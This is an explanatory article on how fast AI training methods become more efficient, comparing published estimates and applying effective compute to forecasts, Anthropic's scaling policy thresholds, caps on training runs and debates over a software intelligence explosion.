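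This figure is close to the 2.8x for training, but neither confirms the other, because developers can trade one kind of efficiency for the other. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute for running a model by about a factor of ten. A developer who does this looks more efficient when measured by the price of using the model, but less efficient when measured by training compute. Raw prices are an even worse guide. They fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

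Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, again looked at training compute but used benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty predicted the model's result on that benchmark. The capability score of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

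To separate compute from efficiency, they needed to know how much a model improves when only its compute grows. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in four sizes with the same recipe. On average, the capability score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. A rough version of the rest of the calculation, using the 5x yearly growth in the largest training budgets that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives, is:

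compute needed for a year's improvement with an unchanged recipe = e^(0.55/0.168) ≈ 26x

actual growth in compute ≈ 5x

efficiency gain = 26 / 5 ≈ 5x

The full calculation gave 6x. The result depends heavily on the slope of 0.168. A lower slope makes compute appear less useful, and efficiency then seems to improve faster, as in Whitfill's argument. The rough calculation gives about 3x with the Llama 2 models' slope of 0.20 and about 20x with the Llama 3.1 models' slope of 0.12. The researchers' figures for these two generations are 4x and 20x, and their full range is 1x to 50x. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

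A second calculation followed the models with the best results for their compute, whether or not they were the most capable of their time. It gave an efficiency gain of 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. In both calculations, the researchers assumed that a gain has the same multiplier at every amount of compute, because they had too little data to test this.

### Catching up with a level already reached

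The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For a series of scores on the index, he measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average with weights he chose was about 60x.

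The rates at individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. An example from Epoch AI shows how such extreme figures can arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. But xAI had probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, and OpenAI did not discover a 5x improvement in that month. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B are often described the same way as Grok 4. Leaving them out lowered Scher's average to 44x but left the median at 16x, so the median is more reliable.

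As one check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. The newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute to answer, which offsets some of the savings in training. But the two models were also close before the newer one was trained to reason, so reasoning can't explain most of the gain.

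Scher was measuring catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A company at the frontier wants to know instead how much better a model it could train next year with the same budget. Catching up is easier, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the older model BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30x only if we leave out the compute used to train BERT. A developer can't use distillation in this way to go beyond the best existing model, because there is no better model to learn from.

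For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the distilled models they could identify. Scher included them because a developer who wants to catch up will use whatever help is available. Both choices make sense, but a single range that combines their results needs an explanation. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, puts the published estimates at 3x to 60x a year. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for its question, which is how soon a small group could train a dangerous model without being noticed.

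Benchmarks probably inflate the catch-up rate too, because developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A critic who thought his method unreliable still expected the compute needed for one high score to fall by about 13x over the following year. They disagreed more about whether catching up counts as algorithmic progress than about how fast it happens.

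### Adding up the known improvements

Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress from 2012 to 2023 by combining the gains from known improvements. Their total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 study's 22,000x. They compare their annual rate of 2.1x with 2.8x, but 22,000x over the same eleven years is 2.5x a year. At 2.8x a year for the whole period, the gap between the two totals would be about 28x.

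They suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their scaling exponents could account for the difference. They left out estimates they considered too uncertain, which were up to 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenizers. Including both would add a factor of 5x and leave a gap of 1.3x.

There may be no gap to explain. The upper end of Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test is 35,860x, which is more than 22,000x. The 2024 estimate is even less certain, as its original confidence interval corresponds to totals from about 600x to more than 600,000,000x over eleven years. The two studies agree within their errors, but those errors are so wide that almost any plausible total would agree with them too.

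The more important disagreement is about whether the yearly rate depends on the compute budget. The 2024 study treats efficiency as improving with time, by the same factor at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues' total applies to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and most of it comes from the transformer, whose advantage grew as budgets did. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. That total is less than the 32x they attribute to a decade of better hardware. If budgets stopped growing, much of the measured progress could stop too.

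*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether additional compute raises scores more for newer models than for older ones, as it should if recent progress depended on scale. It used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The estimated effect of compute was larger in every later period than in the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The first period began in late 2022, when the transformer was already standard, so the result does not cover the earlier switch from LSTMs.

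### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for "the remainder after compute", in a passage quoted in *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*. He thinks most of the remainder is better data. According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text, but now process it heavily and add text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. This spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data saves them.

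Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely agreed in his 2026 article for Epoch AI. He pointed out that DeepSeek-V3 came out less than six years after GPT-2. Gains of 10x a year would make it about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale. His main doubt came from studies that had tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

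Ho's 2024 study attributed most of the gain to q_D, the factor for data. He considers this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. A rise in q_D also doesn't necessarily mean the text was better, since a better optimizer or architecture can help a model learn more from the same text.

Byrnes estimates that most improvements to the core learning method have contributed at most 10x since 2018, so data could still have contributed a lot. If efficiency improved 2.8x a year, total progress from 2018 to 2023 would have been about 180x, and everything he leaves out, including better data, would have to contribute at least 18x.

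*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports the most direct test. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, instead of their loss.

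At the largest budget, the newest dataset improved efficiency by 12x and the newest recipe by 3.7x, so data accounts for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, Gundlach and colleagues' figure of up to 3x for data would account for only about a tenth of the 22,000x gain. Some of this difference arises because the studies cover different periods. The switch from LSTMs to transformers came before 2019, so it adds nothing to the recipe gains in Patel and Han's experiment.

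Multiplying 12x by 3.7x gives 44x, but changing the recipe and dataset together gave 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. Patel and Han still call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Both findings can be true because an extra point on a test can take more compute at some scores than at others, so gains that add in points don't have to multiply in compute.

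The experiment probably overstates the role of filtering in frontier models. Patel and Han expect strict filtering to help large models less, as it did in Reflection AI's tests, partly because large models have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also think the main benefit of better recipes, which small runs can't show, was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and using less memory.

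However, the experiment included no text written by models and no newly commissioned data, both of which are central to Millidge's argument. The tests also favoured certain kinds of text. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, but the tests contained little that training on such material would help with. The datasets could have ranked differently on a coding benchmark.

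### The estimates side by side

Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57x a year is lower than most others. They attribute this to the small scale of their runs and to improvements they didn't test, such as new tokenizers and better handling of long texts.

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates into an average of about 2.5x a year. He gave half the weight to the 3.2x from *The Price of Progress*, and a sixth each to the 2024 study of language models, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale. That part is only 2.6x over the whole period, or 1.09x a year. If its weight were divided between the other two training estimates instead, the average would be about 2.9x.

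Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI article was much higher, 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He wrote that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | accuracy in image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x–6.3x, later 1.5x–64x |
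| Amodei | not stated | 4x | – |
| *The Price of Progress* | GPQA Diamond score, cost of running | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmark score | 6x | 1x–50x |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, sum of known changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x–2.6x, from varying the exponents |
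| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Tadepalli | average of four estimates | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | capability, all training compute | 10x | 2x–50x |

The two loss-based estimates for language models are between 2x and 3x a year. The estimates above 5x all rely on benchmarks or broader measures of capability and put more weight on recent models. They can include gains that loss doesn't measure, such as those from training a model to reason, but also gains from training for the benchmarks. For pretraining at the frontier, 2x to 4x a year fits most of the evidence, and Amodei's guess is at the top of that range. For catching up with an existing model, a rate above 10x a year is plausible.

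Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates. According to Ho, developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to establish a trend. Anthropic once said post-training made it 3x more efficient each year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Combined with a yearly gain of about 3x from pretraining, that would be about 9x a year, close to Ho's guess.

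## From multipliers to effective compute in forecasts

Forecasters want one number that covers both larger training runs and better methods. The usual choice is effective compute, which is the physical compute C of a training run times the compute multiplier M of its methods over a stated baseline:

effective compute = C × M(C)

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and at this budget its methods are 3x as efficient as 2023 methods. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms, because a developer using 2023 methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result.

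Effective compute is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 10²² FLOP against a transformer baseline and about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP against an LSTM baseline. The second figure uses M = 3,250, the multiplier for a fixed transformer budget, because C is the compute the new model actually used. Training the transformer with ten times more physical compute multiplies the first figure by 10 and the second by about 24.

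A 2x efficiency gain doubles effective compute only if the company doesn't use it to cut its budget. Amodei says companies tend to "spend more, not less", and predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon use DeepSeek's innovations in multi-billion-dollar training runs.

### How many months of growth a gain is worth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, a multiplier m is worth as much as

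months of growth = 12 × log m / log 5

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the yearly growth, and varying the growth within that range changes the results only slightly. The last column of the table shows a much slower rate.

| Multiplier | Growth of 6x a year | 5x a year | 4x a year | 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.034x | 0.2 months | 0.2 months | 0.3 months | 0.4 months |
| 1.2x | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |
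| 2x | 4.6 months | 5.2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10x | 15 months | 17 months | 20 months | 30 months |

A typical small gain therefore puts a company about six weeks ahead of where its growing budget alone would have put it, and a very large gain puts it almost a year and a half ahead.

Growth in training compute could well slow down. Part of the 5x annual growth comes from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, and there are economic reasons not to go much beyond that. If duration stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth would fall to about 3.6x a year. Developers could respond by using more chips, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and Epoch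 AI notes that their growth would depend more on total production once that share is large. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, a 10x gain would equal two and a half years of growth.

### Two years ahead

Physical compute that grows 5x a year grows 25x over two years. The table combines this growth with yearly efficiency gains of 1.5x, 3x and 10x, a range that covers most published estimates for frontier models.

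| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute over two years | Years of hardware growth alone for the same result | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 56x | 2.5 | 31% |
| 3x | 225x | 3.4 | 40% |
| 10x | 2,500x | 4.9 | 52% |

The highest forecast is 44 times the lowest after two years, and it would be about 13,000 times the lowest after five. The forecasts differ less in the last column, which uses the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, because loss falls slowly with compute. Dates also differ less than the totals. A forecaster who thinks some ability will appear once effective compute has grown 1,000x would expect it after 3.4 years at the lowest rate and 1.8 years at the highest. Knowing that 1,000x is the right level would matter at least as much as knowing the rate.

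Multiplying the two kinds of growth assumes that methods would improve at the same rate whatever happened to hardware. Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to show how far off this assumption may be. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x (3.5x a year) when measured at the growing levels of training compute used in those years, but 155x (1.9x a year) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A forecast that assumes hardware growth stops but keeps the historical rate of efficiency gains would therefore include gains that depended on hardware growth.

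### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

Companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a model if it had at least 4x the effective compute of the last model fully assessed. The assessment covered, among other things, whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute.

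The policy assumed that frontier training compute had grown 4.2x a year and that algorithms had become 2.8x more efficient each year, which together meant 11.8x annual growth in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute grows 4x in just under seven months, so the two triggers would have come at almost the same interval.

Anthropic also defined pauses in terms of effective compute. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until the security was ready.

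The policy also set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. To the two factors above, Anthropic added a 3x yearly gain from post-training, its own informal estimate:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35x a year

The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or 35² ≈ 1,000x. Squaring the rate magnifies any error in it. The original 95% interval for the 2.8x ran from 1.8x to 6.3x, so the threshold could be between about 500x and 6,300x. The product also combines a gain measured in loss with one measured, very roughly, in performance on tasks.

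Anthropic had already found it hard to predict abilities from scale. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin between the models it tested and a dangerous level of ability. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the requirement, admitting that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

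Anthropic changed its approach again in February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and analyses any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered. Neither rule mentions a 4x rise in effective compute.

The idea still appears in a footnote about the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic now defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall capabilities. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, for an "effective scaleup" of 9x. Doubling the rate fits two years of that progress into one, for 81x. If compute grew 5x instead, the figures would be 15x and 225x. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, which need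 not double the rate of progress.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the size of training runs, and effective compute measures how quickly better methods would weaken such a cap. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

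xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 500 times the proposed cap. At 3x a year, developers under the cap would match it after 5.7 years. At 1.5x they would need 15 years, and at 10x less than three.

Forethought argues that a cap would hold for longer than the 3x rate implies, because many past gains appeared only as training runs grew. It gives a rate of 1.9x a year for a constant budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and matching Grok 4 at that rate would take about ten years. That budget is a million times smaller than the proposed cap, however, so the rate under the cap could be quite different. Developers under a cap could also learn from the outputs of larger models that already exist. Scher's median of 16x a year may be the better guide to that kind of catching up, and at that rate matching Grok 4 would take little more than two years.

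AI 2040, another proposal Forethought discusses, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent ideas more valuable and easier to notice. If the curves of Gundlach and colleagues held over that range, the millionfold increase in compute would make the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM about 200 times as large.

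### Progress without more compute

A software intelligence explosion would be a rapid series of efficiency gains, found largely by AI systems without additional hardware. In terms of effective compute, the multiplier M would have to grow very fast while physical compute C stayed fixed. Josephson was led to ask whether such an explosion is possible by the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years.

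If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. If compute then stopped growing, researchers would have to double efficiency about 2.5 times as often as before to sustain that 15x growth through better methods alone. If the true rate of efficiency growth at constant compute is only 1.9x a year, they would have to double efficiency more than four times as often as they would at that rate.

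Even 1.9x a year may be too high, because most of it comes from the transformer. The transformer accounts for about 60x of the 155x gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, if we extrapolate from the figures that Forethought quotes. The remaining 2.6x over eight years is about 1.1x a year, and research would have to be more than 20 times as fast to raise that to 15x a year. The 1.1x figure is pessimistic, since it leaves out better data and post-training, and discoveries as large as the transformer could happen again.

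Josephson argues that hardware would limit such an explosion. He and his colleagues reviewed several families of language models and concluded that the most valuable advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He estimates that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. In his team's experiments, layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. He credits the transformer with 10x to 50x at large scale.

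The 99% figure is probably misleading. If gains that work at any scale had contributed 3.5x to a total of 350x, they would be 1% of the total by simple division but 21% on a logarithmic scale.

The largest known gains grow with compute, but some are already visible in small experiments. The transformer needed 7x less compute than an LSTM at just 10¹⁶ FLOP, so even a tiny test would have revealed its advantage. But the better split between model size and training data gave almost no gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP and only 1.2x at 10²⁰.

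Multi-query attention is weak evidence for Josephson's case, though he calls it a great example of an advance that depends on scale. Developers use it to save memory when they run a model, but his team measured its effect on training loss. An engineer can also calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training that model.

According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of post-training techniques, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are at the frontier. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders can get. He reasonably defends the view that compute helps research, but gives up the stronger claim that finding the largest gains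 takes runs near the frontier.

The history of the split between model size and data supports both of them. Kaplan and colleagues derived the wrong rule from small runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues got much closer with test runs that used less than 1% of the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher. So researchers can predict a large gain from much smaller runs, but a flaw in the setup can make the prediction wrong, and they may not find out until someone trains a large model.

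### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, directly measured the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

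| Innovation | Compute used in the original paper | Hardware, in trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a method for building tokenizers | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | – |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

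All the experiments in the transformer paper together used about a millionth of the compute that Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. But total compute is not the only constraint. ZeRO's inventors needed a large cluster to test it, even though they didn't need to train a model to the end.

Barnett then found that a strict limit would have prevented only about half of the innovations, whether it capped compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 or hardware at eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

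Discoveries are using more compute, though. Among those that used a meaningful amount, total compute per discovery rose 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Chip performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. Frontier training runs grew about twice as fast as the experiments, so a typical published discovery used a shrinking fraction of the compute in a frontier run. If Barnett's trends continue, the median discovery in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

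Barnett's totals leave out most of the compute used in research. They cover published, successful experiments, but not failed ideas, earlier work that a discovery built on, or later tests in large models. The failures could take a lot of compute. In the nanoGPT contest, AI agents needed about 10,000 runs to find a 1.02x improvement. Barnett also points out that researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so in this respect the totals could overstate how much they needed.

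DeepSeek's reported chip supply suggests how large the hidden part can be. Amodei mentions reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, which is only about 56 hours on that many chips. Some of the remaining chip time went to serving users and training other models, but Amodei says the extra chips are also for developing the ideas behind the models. DeepSeek is therefore a poor example of research with very little compute.

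Counting innovations also gives RMSNorm's 1.09x gain the same weight as the transformer's far larger one. Barnett suggests comparing the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain but does not do so. For the transformer, the comparison would strengthen his argument, because it produced the largest gain on the list and took among the least compute to discover. But a compute cap that let researchers invent the transformer would still have kept them from getting most of its benefit, which appears only in much larger training runs.

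This difference between finding a method and benefiting from it explains part of a disagreement over export controls. Barnett expects the controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, where existing chips are probably enough for the experiments. Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery and testing of the largest gains. Barnett's data favour his view for ideas published in the past, but he did not cover research on post-training or research inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

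### Scale dependence on both sides of the argument

Forethought accepts that most past gains depended on scale but thinks this could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because past progress was slower at constant compute. It could be more likely because, Forethought argues, each level of compute may allow methods that do nothing at lower levels, so the past is a poor guide to how many remain. If training runs reached 10³² FLOP and then stopped growing, researchers at that level might find many ideas that they could not have found at 10²⁷.

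The first argument is supported by numbers, although they come from small experiments and mostly from one discovery. The second is a reason to be less certain about the rate, which makes both very fast and very slow progress more plausible. Forethought uses analogies to argue that there are more ideas to find at larger scales, for example that there is probably more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten. It also relies on the belief that reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is inconclusive.

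The past rate is most relevant if compute stops growing soon, near the levels researchers already know, while the possibility of undiscovered methods matters more if compute grows by several orders of magnitude before it stops.

### Where a single number fails

A model's abilities don't all improve at the same rate, so its effective compute depends on the ability measured. Amodei put DeepSeek-V3 about 2x behind the best American models on the scaling curve, but wrote that on coding and some other tasks there was "just no comparison" with Claude. The gap between abilities is even wider with reasoning training, where estimated multipliers range from about 1x to 100x depending on the benchmark.

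Averaging effective compute across domains can hide a gain that a safety test is meant to catch. In 2025, Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Suppose a new model gained 4x in coding but only 1.5x in science. The geometric mean of the two is about 2.4x, which would not trigger an assessment under the 4x rule, even though the coding gain alone would.

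Effective compute calculated from pretraining can also miss a change in what developers are scaling. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capabilities. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI says training compute has grown steadily at 5x a year since 2020. A forecaster in 2023 who extended that growth and assumed a constant yearly gain in efficiency would have had no reason to expect capabilities to improve faster.

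A multiplier measured at one scale can be wrong at another, even for the same ability. A better split between model size and data gives a 1.2x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and an 18x gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who applied the 1.2x gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would underestimate effective compute by a factor of 15, which equals about 20 months of growth in training budgets. With strict data filtering, applying the small-scale gain at a larger scale would make the forecast too high.
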